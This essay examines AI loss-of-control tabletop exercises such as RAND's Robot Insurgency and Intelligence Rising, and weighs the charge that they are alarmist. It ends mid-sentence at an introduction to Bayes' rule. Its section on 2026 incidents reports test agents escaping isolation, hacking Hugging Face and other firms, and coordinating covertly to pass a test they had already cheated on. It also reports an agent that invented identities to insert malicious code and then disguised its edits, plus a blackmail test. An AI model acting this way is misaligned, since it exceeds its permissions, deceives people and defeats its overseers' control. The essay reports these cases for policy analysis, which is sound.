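# AI loss-of-control exercises as advocacy, and the charge of alarmism

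## What these exercises are and what they are accused of

A loss-of-control exercise is a simulated emergency in which participants, usually a mix of officials, AI specialists and policy analysts, act out what governments and companies would do if humans lost control of advanced AI systems. They take roles, hear news of the crisis and argue about how to respond, typically for two to four hours. Think tanks, universities and nonprofit groups run most of the well-known exercises. AI companies run related ones. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that leading labs were rehearsing for a political revolt against their products. Organisers describe loss-of-control exercises as preparation for an emergency that nobody has rehearsed. Critics call them fearmongering, or a way to promote a policy agenda in the form of a drill.

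Simulation exercises were used long before anyone applied them to AI loss of control. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) notes that armed forces have long trained officers with wargames, that researchers were gaming nuclear catastrophes by the 1960s, and that companies now rehearse supply-chain failures and cyberattacks in a similar way. A company rehearsing a cyberattack can check its script against many real attacks, but no loss of control on the scale these exercises depict has occurred to provide the same check.

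Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that when analysts don't yet know which factors matter in a policy problem, or how they relate, a game can help to reveal them. They also expect American policy on advanced AI to take shape mostly through crises, so they want officials to have thought about a crisis before one comes. Critics are suspicious of these games because, with so much unknown, whoever writes the scenario has to supply most of the facts.

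### The vocabulary

In a *tabletop exercise*, participants take roles and respond through discussion to an unfolding fictional crisis. In a *wargame*, the players' decisions change what happens next, as determined by rules or an umpire. People often use "wargame" for both, but the difference matters for the charge of alarmism. If players in a wargame shut down the right data centre on the first turn, the second turn should go better for them, whereas in a simple tabletop exercise the second turn may be exactly what the organisers wrote beforehand.

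Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort games more finely, by how much work they take. The lightest type is the decision game, which lasts an hour or two. The facilitator describes a situation and asks the players what they would do and why, and their answers usually don't affect the story. Tabletop exercises fall between decision games and full-scale wargames, which run for days and can take a year to plan. Under this scheme, some events that organisers call tabletop exercises look more like decision games, so the label doesn't reliably indicate how much the players can change.

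The *facilitator* runs the exercise, presents events and guides the discussion. *Adjudication* means deciding what follows from a player's action, by rule, by dice or by the facilitator's judgement. Some games give that job to a "white cell", one or more people who only adjudicate, which can help when players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity. The *premise* is the set of facts that players are given, before or during play, and cannot change.

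*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Misuse is different, because a criminal who uses an AI model to break into a bank is still directing the model. Many loss-of-control scenarios also involve *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at almost all intellectual tasks. Definitions of AGI are disputed. Smith and colleagues point out that some require human-level performance on every intellectual task, while others stress the ability to reach superhuman levels quickly.

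An *after-action report* is the organisers' written account of an exercise and their conclusions from it. In the games that Smith and colleagues describe, a notetaker records the discussion, and analysts who watched then compare notes from several runs. They identify the questions on which the players' decisions depended, and the tools and plans the players wanted. Notetakers also record needs that the discussion implied but no player voiced. Someone who wasn't in the room therefore gets an account that the organisers' own staff have filtered at least twice.

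### Three exercises

RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, runs the "Day After" AGI games through its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. A session lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation. The players often act as the senior committee that advises the US president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario closest to a pure loss of control is Robot Insurgency, in which a cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls. Its four published runs, which began in spring 2025, had 50 players in total, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

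The number of RAND games has grown quickly. Around the time that Predd, Chessen and Smith published *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025), the first after-action report in the series, Girven, also of RAND, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number at "hundreds". That total covers all subjects, and many of the games have nothing to do with runaway AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes games that used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands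 and France, in a scenario where criminals exploit a government-backed model.

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 with a three-person role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge was one of the players, and the game "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Avin and colleagues at several universities turned the idea into a structured game, which the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen since 2022. A standard session lasts about four hours and has four to 12 players, who act as governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. Each round covers two years. This game starts with the competition, and the players may or may not reach a catastrophe.

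Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who include the game's designers, draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which total almost 200 hours. The count excludes games that used a rule the designers added in 2023, so the true total is higher. The groups included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. Five games, with 20 to 60 people each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games had some players with expert knowledge of the field.

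The third exercise comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, was formerly a governance researcher at OpenAI. The group became widely known in April 2025, when Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story of rapid AI progress with two alternative endings. The exercise picks up that story in April 2027, just after an American company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. It takes four hours and suits eight to 14 people. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives an undated total of more than 30 runs, with players from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as congressional staffers and journalists. Other groups run it too, so the number of games played worldwide is unknown. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, in *AI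 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, advertised a session that opens in January 2028 instead.

### What a game can be for

Organisers who use a game for *analysis* want to find out something they don't know. RAND's researchers ask which questions players struggle to answer in a crisis, what capabilities the players wish they had, and which plans somebody ought to write beforehand. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Such a game has to give players enough freedom to surprise the organisers, and somebody has to keep a good record of what the players do.

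In *education*, the organisers already have a lesson they want the players to grasp. Gruetzemacher and colleagues class Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game, though they think it is also useful for exploring possible futures. It is reasonable for teachers to choose the lesson in advance, just as a flight instructor can set a simulator to stall the engine on cue. An educational exercise should be judged by whether its lesson is true and whether the players learn it.

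An exercise is *persuasion* when its organisers want players to leave with a changed belief or more willing to act on one. The first function CSER lists for Intelligence Rising is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to government and corporate policy teams and to students. Whether that counts as education or persuasion depends on how settled the danger is. An organiser who wants officials to find a disputed danger plausible is arguing a case, however sincerely, whereas an instructor who teaches evacuation routes relies on facts that nobody in the building disputes.

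Most of these games do more than one of the three jobs, partly because senior officials have little time and the discussion that teaches them also gives the organisers research material. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a Washington workshop that served to teach, to gather material and to support a public argument. The institute's staff first presented their own research on AI risks, then led participants through a suspected loss of control at an AI company. Afterwards they announced that the simulation had made "one thing clear", that current models of crisis response may not be equipped for AI-driven threats, and said they would use what they had learned in their next research project.

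A game can also be put to a new use after it is played. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) presented Intelligence Rising as a project that "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition, which treats a teaching game as evidence. The designers built the game to have companies race ahead unless governments act early, so watching companies race ahead can explain that idea to players without confirming it.

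The AI Futures Project has drawn on its exercises for two publications with different aims. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, used wargames among other sources and says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". *AI 2040*, which the group released in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. It also cites tabletop exercises among its sources, but calls itself "a recommendation, not a prediction".

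### Four claims inside one accusation

Someone who calls an exercise alarmist may mean that it exaggerates the danger, that its outcome is fixed in advance, that its real aim is to promote a policy, or that its organisers or funders have an interest. People tend to treat evidence for one of these charges as evidence for the rest. But an exercise can be fair and its danger real even if a donor with a cause paid for it, and a disinterested organiser doesn't guarantee either.

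The claim of exaggeration is about the real danger from AI, so what players decide in an exercise is not evidence for or against it. *Alarmism* in the strict sense means presenting a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports, and a critic may object to one of these and accept the others. RAND's games, for instance, are set 12 to 18 months in the future. A critic could grant that AI agents might someday escape control and still reject that timeline. The relevant evidence is what AI systems can do, what has already gone wrong with them, and how well forecasts have held up.

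*Steering* means designing or running an exercise so that participants reach a conclusion chosen beforehand, whatever they do. The scenario, the rules and the facilitator's instructions can all show it, but the best evidence would be a record of how several runs ended when players made different choices. It also matters whether the events or the conclusions were fixed. Players may still be free to disagree about the right response when the story gets worse on a set schedule, and a game with dozens of endings may lead every group to the same lesson.

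The claim about a hidden policy aim concerns what the organisers intend. Useful evidence includes their stated goals, whether they favoured the policy before the first game, and whether they publish results that count against it. The word "real" implies concealment, which makes the accusation more serious than it first appears. Showing that an organisation used a game to support a proposal is fairly easy when the organisation says so. Showing that it misled the players about the purpose would take more evidence, such as a discrepancy between the invitation they received and the organisers' internal plans.

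Readers can find organisers' interests in funding statements, fees, and the past and present jobs of the staff. These interests need not be financial. A researcher whose reputation rests on a forecast has a stake in its coming true, or at least in people taking it seriously, and so does an organisation that exists to reduce a particular risk. The AI Futures Project states, for example, that Thomas Larsen, the lead author of *AI 2040*, previously founded an AI safety advocacy organisation. This gives readers reason to check the scenario and the rules more closely. Showing that an interest altered either of them would take evidence of what the organisers or funders changed, such as earlier drafts of the scenario or a funder's comments on them.

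## The critics' arguments and the organisers' answers

Very little of the published criticism is about the exercises. Writers who accuse the AI safety community of alarmism have mostly criticised films, open letters, forecasts and company executives, and their arguments need some adapting to apply to an event where the audience can talk back. The most specific criticism of Intelligence Rising comes from its own designers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the people who built the game also run it, and that they push its stories "in particular directions".

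### Fearmongering

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, is a persistent critic of what she calls AI doomerism. In 2023 she drew up a list of ways to recognise a "doomer", which appeared in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. It starts with "making up fake scenarios in which AI will wipe out humanity", followed by not bothering to back them up with evidence. She called the result "Panic-as-a-Business", because some people who spread the fear also make their living from it. Her list applies to loss-of-control exercises, since they all use made-up scenarios, though she may not have had them in mind.

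Weiss-Blatt makes a more useful argument in a later piece. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) objects to a documentary scene in which an interviewee says that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail a fictional employee "on its own". She replies that Anthropic's researchers had put the model under strong pressure and gone through hundreds of prompts before they got that behaviour. Viewers who hear about the blackmail but not the set-up will get a false idea of what the model normally does. Similarly, if a news story reports that officials lost control of AI in a simulation but leaves out what the organisers told them at the start, readers may mistake part of the script for a finding.

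Weiss-Blatt also argues that alarm does harm. In December 2025 she wrote about a co-founder of the activist group Stop AI, who believed that OpenAI was going to kill everyone on Earth. According to the group, he assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over the threat. Although a discussion among civil servants is very different from this case, organisers who try to make extinction feel real take on some responsibility for how players act on that feeling.

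*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a sceptical paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces the fear of AI partly to films of the nuclear age, such as *Fail Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*, which taught audiences that uncontrolled science puts humanity at risk. It also blames a loss of faith in democratic societies, and it points out that nuclear weapons are the only existing technology that could cause an existential catastrophe. This may explain why people find AI takeover stories gripping, but it doesn't show that the stories are false. The history is a better argument against scenario writers who borrow from films, and RAND invites that criticism with a title like "Robot Insurgency".

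Organisers answer that they are preparing people for a possible crisis without predicting that it will happen. Smith and colleagues describe AGI as hypothetical and justify their game as contingency planning. *Rehearsing the Future*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that real crises tend to go wrong in the same way: governments, companies and researchers coordinate badly under uncertainty, as they did in the coronavirus pandemic, and have had little practice working together. Another post, *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, uses as a model five exercises that Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice organised around an authoritarian candidate winning the US presidency. The 175 participants included Republicans and Democrats. The post recommends such exercises for "long-tail risks", meaning unlikely events with very bad consequences.

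The fire drill comparison is a good answer as long as the organisers claim only that the crisis could happen. People who run a fire drill aren't predicting when the building will burn. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that in the first official version of Intelligence Rising, they made AI progress faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to conclude that progress "might be faster than they expected". This gives the charge of alarmism some basis, because the game showed the danger arriving sooner than its designers expected.

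In the designers' defence, the game's sped-up pace proved more accurate than their real estimates, "to our chagrin", as they put it. They also say they did not intend to convince players that the pace was accurate. The charge of exaggeration is now much weaker, at least about speed. But the designers couldn't have known that the faster pace would prove more accurate, and a player in 2020 had no way of telling that the people running the game thought it too fast, unless the facilitator said so.

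Games answer one complaint about doom scenarios better than essays do. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that doomers treat people as "game pieces" who respond sensibly to careful arguments, and leave out bad faith, impulsiveness and petty rivalries. A game with human players includes some of this behaviour. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that most teams in Intelligence Rising behaved deceptively in private while criticising others in public. But games answer the complaint only partly, because the players are acting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also note that even American players were poor at switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

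### The agent incidents of 2026

Weiss-Blatt could say that researchers had worked to produce the behaviour in the blackmail test, but that is harder to say about the events of July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using difficult tasks on computers that it meant to keep isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got past the isolation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to find out what the models could do. It called the incident a "warning shot" and said that the agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed".

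METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident without payment from OpenAI. Glyn Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Techdirt, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that a few agents had broken out. Instead, 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them had worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

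The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed during the attack on Hugging Face came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly expected the grading software to require more. The attack did not improve their scores.

RAND's Robot Insurgency makes a good comparison, because it too begins with a cyberattack by AI agents.

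| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who directed the agents | Nobody | Nobody |
| Targets | Vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems, later factories | Servers and credentials at Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| Harm | 26 people dead in Los Angeles, disruption worldwide | Stolen credentials and limited private data |
| Motive | Unknown | Passing a cybersecurity test |
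| Time until someone identified the source | About one week | Nine days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers |
| State of the agents at that point | Spreading through digital systems worldwide | Still in test runs that OpenAI could stop |

The incident supports the opening of the scenario, because it showed that AI agents can now break into other organisations without being told to, and that some time can pass before anyone knows who is responsible. It gives much less support to the rest of the scenario. Nobody died, no agent took over a factory, and OpenAI was able to halt the test runs and quarantine the main model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that the agents "escaped its control", which fairly describes those days in July. It was not a loss of control in the stricter sense, since OpenAI had a clear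 way to regain it.

However, OpenAI could use that power only once it knew it needed to. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to them came on 19 July. Exercise designers could learn more from those weeks than from another robot-uprising scenario, because several people at OpenAI each had part of the evidence and nobody put it together.

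*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists later disclosures of incidents involving models from Anthropic, Meta and Google as well as OpenAI. Anthropic found that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Google's Gemini also hacked three companies, in one case by guessing passwords. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that held health statistics, though the government said the agent reached no personal information. An Anthropic model that was generating and performing example tasks on random webpages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

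In some ways the most disturbing case is a smaller one. Moody quotes a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute that, during a security evaluation, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Loss-of-control scenarios often include an AI system that deceives people to get its way, which sceptics have tended to treat as science fiction.

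These incidents are also rare, at least on Anthropic's figures. The company found three cases in more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000, though it later disclosed a fourth. A low rate is less reassuring when systems run millions of times, or when hundreds of agents can join in once one has found a way out. Still, it means the incidents are evidence of what agents sometimes do, not of a general tendency to try to escape.

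The exercises also don't show how likely extinction is. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, surveyed the alarm that had built up by September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that AI could take over the entire internet in six to 12 months. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Someone can share his priorities and still want a plan for the next escaped agent, without accepting Hubinger's number.

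### Did the agents "go rogue"?

Several writers accept that the incidents were serious but reject the description of the AI as "rogue". Deven Desai, who teaches business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026) that only humans go rogue. He thinks companies could have done a great deal to prevent the attacks, and that headlines about rogue AI suggest they could have done little. He argues that developers who don't specify what software may do shouldn't be surprised when it tries everything that might achieve its goal, a problem computer scientists have known for decades. Moody also dislikes the word, seeing it as an anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but hides the important issues.

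Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* similarly locates the danger in AI doing "exactly what we ask, at scale and without mercy". Its examples are the trading algorithms that set off a sudden market crash and the YouTube recommendations that promoted misinformation because it held people's attention. Ortutay also reports that industry critics attribute many of the incidents to security lapses by the companies.

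How well this fits depends on the incident, but it fits the Anthropic tests closely. CSIRO's *AI Alignment* explains that Anthropic's agents had been told they were in a simulation but had mistakenly been given access to real systems. An agent that attacks a real company because it has good reason to think the company is fictional has made an error that its developers set up. Meta likewise blamed a testing misconfiguration for giving a model internet access.

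OpenAI's case partly supports Desai. The company lowered its safeguards, missed early signs, and found that training had reinforced the habit of looking for ways around the rules. But isolating the agents was itself a limit, and they worked around it. Their recorded reasoning shows that some of them registered the problem. One noted that Hugging Face was potentially outside the "intended scope" of the task and that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but the attack continued. The agents therefore did more than exploit a gap where nobody had thought to write a rule, though it would be wrong to read human defiance into the record.

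Desai's argument is about who is responsible and doesn't change the size of the danger. Smith and colleagues' scenario requires only agents that nobody controls, not a hostile machine. The critics do have a point about how the exercise's story directs the players' attention. RAND's players were told about a rogue AI with no known motives, and they spent part of their time on its psychology and asked for a better understanding of what such an agent might want. In the Hugging Face incident, the motive was a test score. In a more realistic second turn, the players might phone a company's security team to find out what it knew in May.

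The players correctly identified attribution as an important problem. It was their main worry because the best response to an attack by China was incompatible with the best response to an attack by runaway software. Ortutay describes a real case in which attribution was difficult. The research lab Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. When it reported this in late September, it said the tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. RAND's players had identified this problem more than a year earlier, using a scenario that many people would have called far-fetched.

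### Distraction from present harms

Other critics care less about whether the scenarios are realistic than about what they crowd out. The AI Now Institute, a New York organisation that studies the social consequences of AI, has republished part of a *Nature* article in which the institute's director, Amba Kak, comments on technology leaders' open letters about AI risk. Kak says they are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". According to the article, doomsday talk also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and regulation.

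Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at the European watchdog AlgorithmWatch, supports the argument with history in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril notes that a 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. Politicians were then discussing documented problems such as discrimination. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was repeating the language of existential risk and praising the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, von der Leyen pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act.

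Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes the milder case that resources are limited and more urgent harms should come first. It accepts that developers will eventually have to deal with existential risk, but says that there is "still plenty of time". That judgement relied on a view of the technology that is now outdated. In July 2025 the article said that AI firms were not very close to building a system that could threaten people, and it dismissed the AI agents of the day as "glitchy". A year later, OpenAI's agents were finding previously unknown security flaws and organising themselves by the hundred. Discrimination by algorithms is no less harmful than it was, so critics can still argue for putting such harms first, but the claim that there is "plenty of time" no longer adds much to that argument.

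Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The researchers compared how worried each group was about different dangers. If existential risk were a distraction, people who had read the catastrophic headlines should have cared less about immediate harms such as bias.

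The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one danger makes people worry less about another. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones in the first place.

Kayser-Bril's complaint, however, is about what politicians do, which a survey of the public can't establish. People can worry about two problems at once more easily than a legislature can pass laws on both. A deputy secretary who spends an afternoon in a crisis game can't use that time to work on discrimination in hiring software. To test the argument properly for exercises, somebody would have to track which meetings the officials held afterwards, which proposals they backed and what they dropped.

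Intelligence Rising contains evidence for both sides. Players can try to reduce "concerns", which are the harmful consequences of AI products, and one of the designers' main conclusions is that AI can destabilise society well before it becomes extremely advanced. Axios reported that risks such as misinformation and bias arrive early in the story. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example of what they consider poor, reactive government, in which some government players are "focused on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons" while companies pursue large-scale automation or radically transformative AI. AlgorithmWatch might think those players have the right priorities.

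RAND's players couldn't tell who was behind the attack, so they came up with "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Better defences also protect a water company from ordinary criminals. To the extent that an exercise produces recommendations like these, it takes little attention away from present problems. The distraction argument is stronger against a game whose main lesson concerns a treaty on superintelligence.

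### Doom talk as a gift to the industry

Kayser-Bril's larger claim is that talk of existential risk serves the AI companies. Tobacco firms in the 1950s responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, and most industries with a dangerous product have since done something similar. AI executives, he argues, did the opposite and advertised the danger. Pointing to a future catastrophe made current problems look small and let the executives present themselves as the only people able to handle their creations. In 2023 Weiss-Blatt had borrowed the line "The paranoia is the marketing" to say much the same about OpenAI.

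Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of companies' claims about their language models, thinks that people who sincerely warned that AGI was close, hoping to slow AI down, gave the companies free publicity and helped to convince the White House that language models were vital to national survival. His main example is the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of the company's AI for mass surveillance and for drones without human control. Marcus suggests that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, responded so aggressively "perhaps in part because of the hype".

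Marcus is right to qualify this claim with "perhaps", and his whole argument depends on the claim. Governments have other reasons to want powerful AI, including its visible usefulness, and he cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the products. In the summer of 2025 he also believed that forecasts of AGI in two or three years didn't "pass the sniff test", partly because he could hardly find a field in which language models acted without human intervention. That reason no longer holds after the events of 2026. Marcus himself wants society to work much harder on AI safety, so he disagrees with the organisers about timing and tactics.

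The companies don't seem to have handled the 2026 incidents as if danger were good for business. Google disclosed its hacks after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them, according to Ortutay. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach of the health portal. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and held back a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. This conduct does fit a narrower version of Kayser-Bril's theory fairly well, in which companies willingly discuss a possible future catastrophe but are more reluctant to discuss what their agents have recently done.

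Critics can judge an exercise by whether its scenario flatters the people who build AI. A scenario in which a superhuman AI appears from nowhere and baffles everyone does, unlike one that starts with a company's weak safeguards and ignored warnings. By this test, Intelligence Rising is hard to mistake for an advertisement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies in the game lecture governments about safety while cutting corners themselves. When a team was about to release its most advanced AI, the facilitator nearly always offered the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team ever waited.

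The charge that these exercises speed up the AI race is harder to dismiss. The *Nature* article that AI Now republished says that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop and control it. Intelligence Rising presents that image to its players for four hours. Its designers think the most advanced AI would probably give whoever got it first a decisive strategic advantage, or at least appear to, and they are more worried than they used to be that a state falling behind will attack. A defence official could leave such a game convinced that a treaty is needed, or that the United States must not come second. The designers plainly hope players will favour a treaty, but their paper draws on the impressions of three facilitators, so it can't show which conclusion players left with.

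### A policy agenda in disguise

Critics accuse the organisers of these games of really promoting a policy, a charge that readers can check against what organisers write about their aims. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that Intelligence Rising is meant both to explore plausible futures and "to raise awareness of the catastrophic and existential risks associated with advanced ...". The first question in their study of 43 games is what insights "need to be communicated to decision-makers and policymakers". They answer that the seriousness of the worst risks "must be impressed upon governments", and warn that good governance may be difficult to achieve if states wait for a warning shot before acting.

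They also have views on what should be done. The best outcomes in their games came from early recognition of the problem, years of building trust and international agreements with strict verification. They judge that nationalising AI companies, especially combined with such agreements, "most effectively solves the coordination challenges" and gives players the best chance of winning, though they admit that some games with nationalisation still ended in deception and conflict. Nationalisation is a drastic policy, and the evidence for it here is thin because it comes from a small number of games in which the facilitators decided what nationalisation would lead to.

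Ross Gruetzemacher was more direct in 2025, when he told Axios that he would like members of the Trump administration to play the game, and that it would be great to help them "realize that there has to be some sort of coordination or cooperation". He added that this was a national security concern and had nothing to do with diversity policy. By saying "realize", he treated the need for coordination as settled, so he knew what he wanted the officials to conclude before they played.

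Intelligence Rising does have a policy agenda, but the charge that it is disguised is weak, because the evidence for it comes from a journal article and an interview with a news site, both under the designers' own names. Still, a civil servant who accepts an invitation to explore possible futures may never see either, so organisers would do well to state both the exploratory purpose and the policy agenda at the start of the session.

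Whether players of Intelligence Rising are free to decide that coordination is unnecessary depends on its rules and on how its facilitators respond to unwelcome moves. Gruetzemacher's hopes for the Trump administration don't reveal either.

RAND's stated purpose is to prepare for crises, and the main results of Robot Insurgency fit that purpose. Players wanted to be able to attribute an attack quickly and to analyse an unfamiliar AI system at short notice. They also wanted infrastructure that could survive the attack and a response plan prepared in advance. None of these takeaways is a call to slow AI development, and someone who thinks AGI is a century away could support most of them as protection against ordinary cyberattacks.

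RAND's researchers write that they "chose to lean into" the risk of losing control of AI because, although it is unclear how the risk might appear, people often describe its potential size as very large. Critics such as Weiss-Blatt would ask who describes it that way, and would point out that a frightening reputation is a poor substitute for evidence. The choice is easier to defend as a way to find gaps in a plan, where an extreme case can be useful, than as a judgement about what is likely to happen.

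The contrast with Intelligence Rising may also narrow over time. So far RAND's reports on the game have mostly collected what players said they needed. Once they have enough runs of a single scenario, Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends and judge which policies the American government and others should pursue. RAND will then also be using games to recommend policy, and readers will need to ask how much of each recommendation came from the players.

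## What the starting scenario decides in advance

In RAND's Robot Insurgency, players give their judgements about a crisis that RAND devised. The two-hour session has two turns, and players have much more freedom in the first.

### Two hours, two turns

An expert first briefs the players on a cyberattack that has hit vehicles, robots and utilities and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks in other countries, and nobody knows who is behind them.

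The players can question the expert. The facilitator then takes them through their objectives, their options and the likely consequences. Some of the options are presented as the work of the players' staffs. The players must decide how to act while the attacker is unknown, how to respond to the attack, and how to prevent another.

All four groups spent part of this turn discussing who was behind the attack. If it was China, the players would consider it an act of war and want to deter China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they would want a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a runaway AI, they would want to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push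 them towards more aggressive measures.

They were less sure how to shut anything down. Every group doubted that the government could switch off vulnerable machines on a large scale, so the players asked which systems were most at risk and which to unplug first. With no better list, they used the Department of Homeland Security's existing categories of critical infrastructure. Some thought that off switches would have to be physically built into the machines. Two groups also discussed what the government could have done before the crisis, and players there worried about what putting switches in so many products would mean for security and civil rights.

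The second turn is set a week later, when the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack and have spread worldwide. The agents don't communicate. The facilitator asks the players to reconsider their earlier advice and decide what to do now.

All four groups wanted to attack the agents, but they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group also wanted to cooperate with China and thought a back channel set up before such a crisis would help. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

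RAND had already decided that AI was responsible, so the players could not conclude in the second turn that it was China or a criminal gang. They apparently could not stop the agents from spreading either. Smith and colleagues describe only one second turn, so a group that had isolated suspect data centres would hear the same news as a group that had prepared for war. RAND also told the players to assume that vulnerabilities were about the same as in the present, so the attackers had better AI while defences had not improved.

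These choices affect how to read one of the main findings. Many players thought an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. RAND's writers had decided the extent of that spread. If the agents had reached half as many systems, the players might have been more hopeful.

RAND could have chosen a different attacker. The research objective covered large cyberattacks by AI agents, whether a state controlled the agents or they acted on their own, so a Chinese operation using AI agents would also have fitted. The team chose to "lean into" loss of control as a decision about what to study, and Smith and colleagues don't present it as anything else.

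Making AI the culprit in every run has a practical drawback, even for someone who shares RAND's concerns. An official who remembers that lesson during a real attack might be too quick to suspect a runaway agent, and could ask for Beijing's help against an attack that Beijing had launched. The exercise would test attribution better if the culprit varied from run to run and the players knew this. RAND has instead suggested giving future players the ability to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or setting the game in a country that has invested in protecting its infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether such investments help.

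The Institute for Security and Technology's workshop in Washington left more for its players to work out. They received ambiguous intelligence about a "potential" loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference, and could reasonably decide that the AI was not the main problem.

### Premises and probabilities

Someone who has spent two hours fighting rogue AI agents may leave thinking that such an attack is more likely than they thought that morning. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why the attack in the game can't justify this. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

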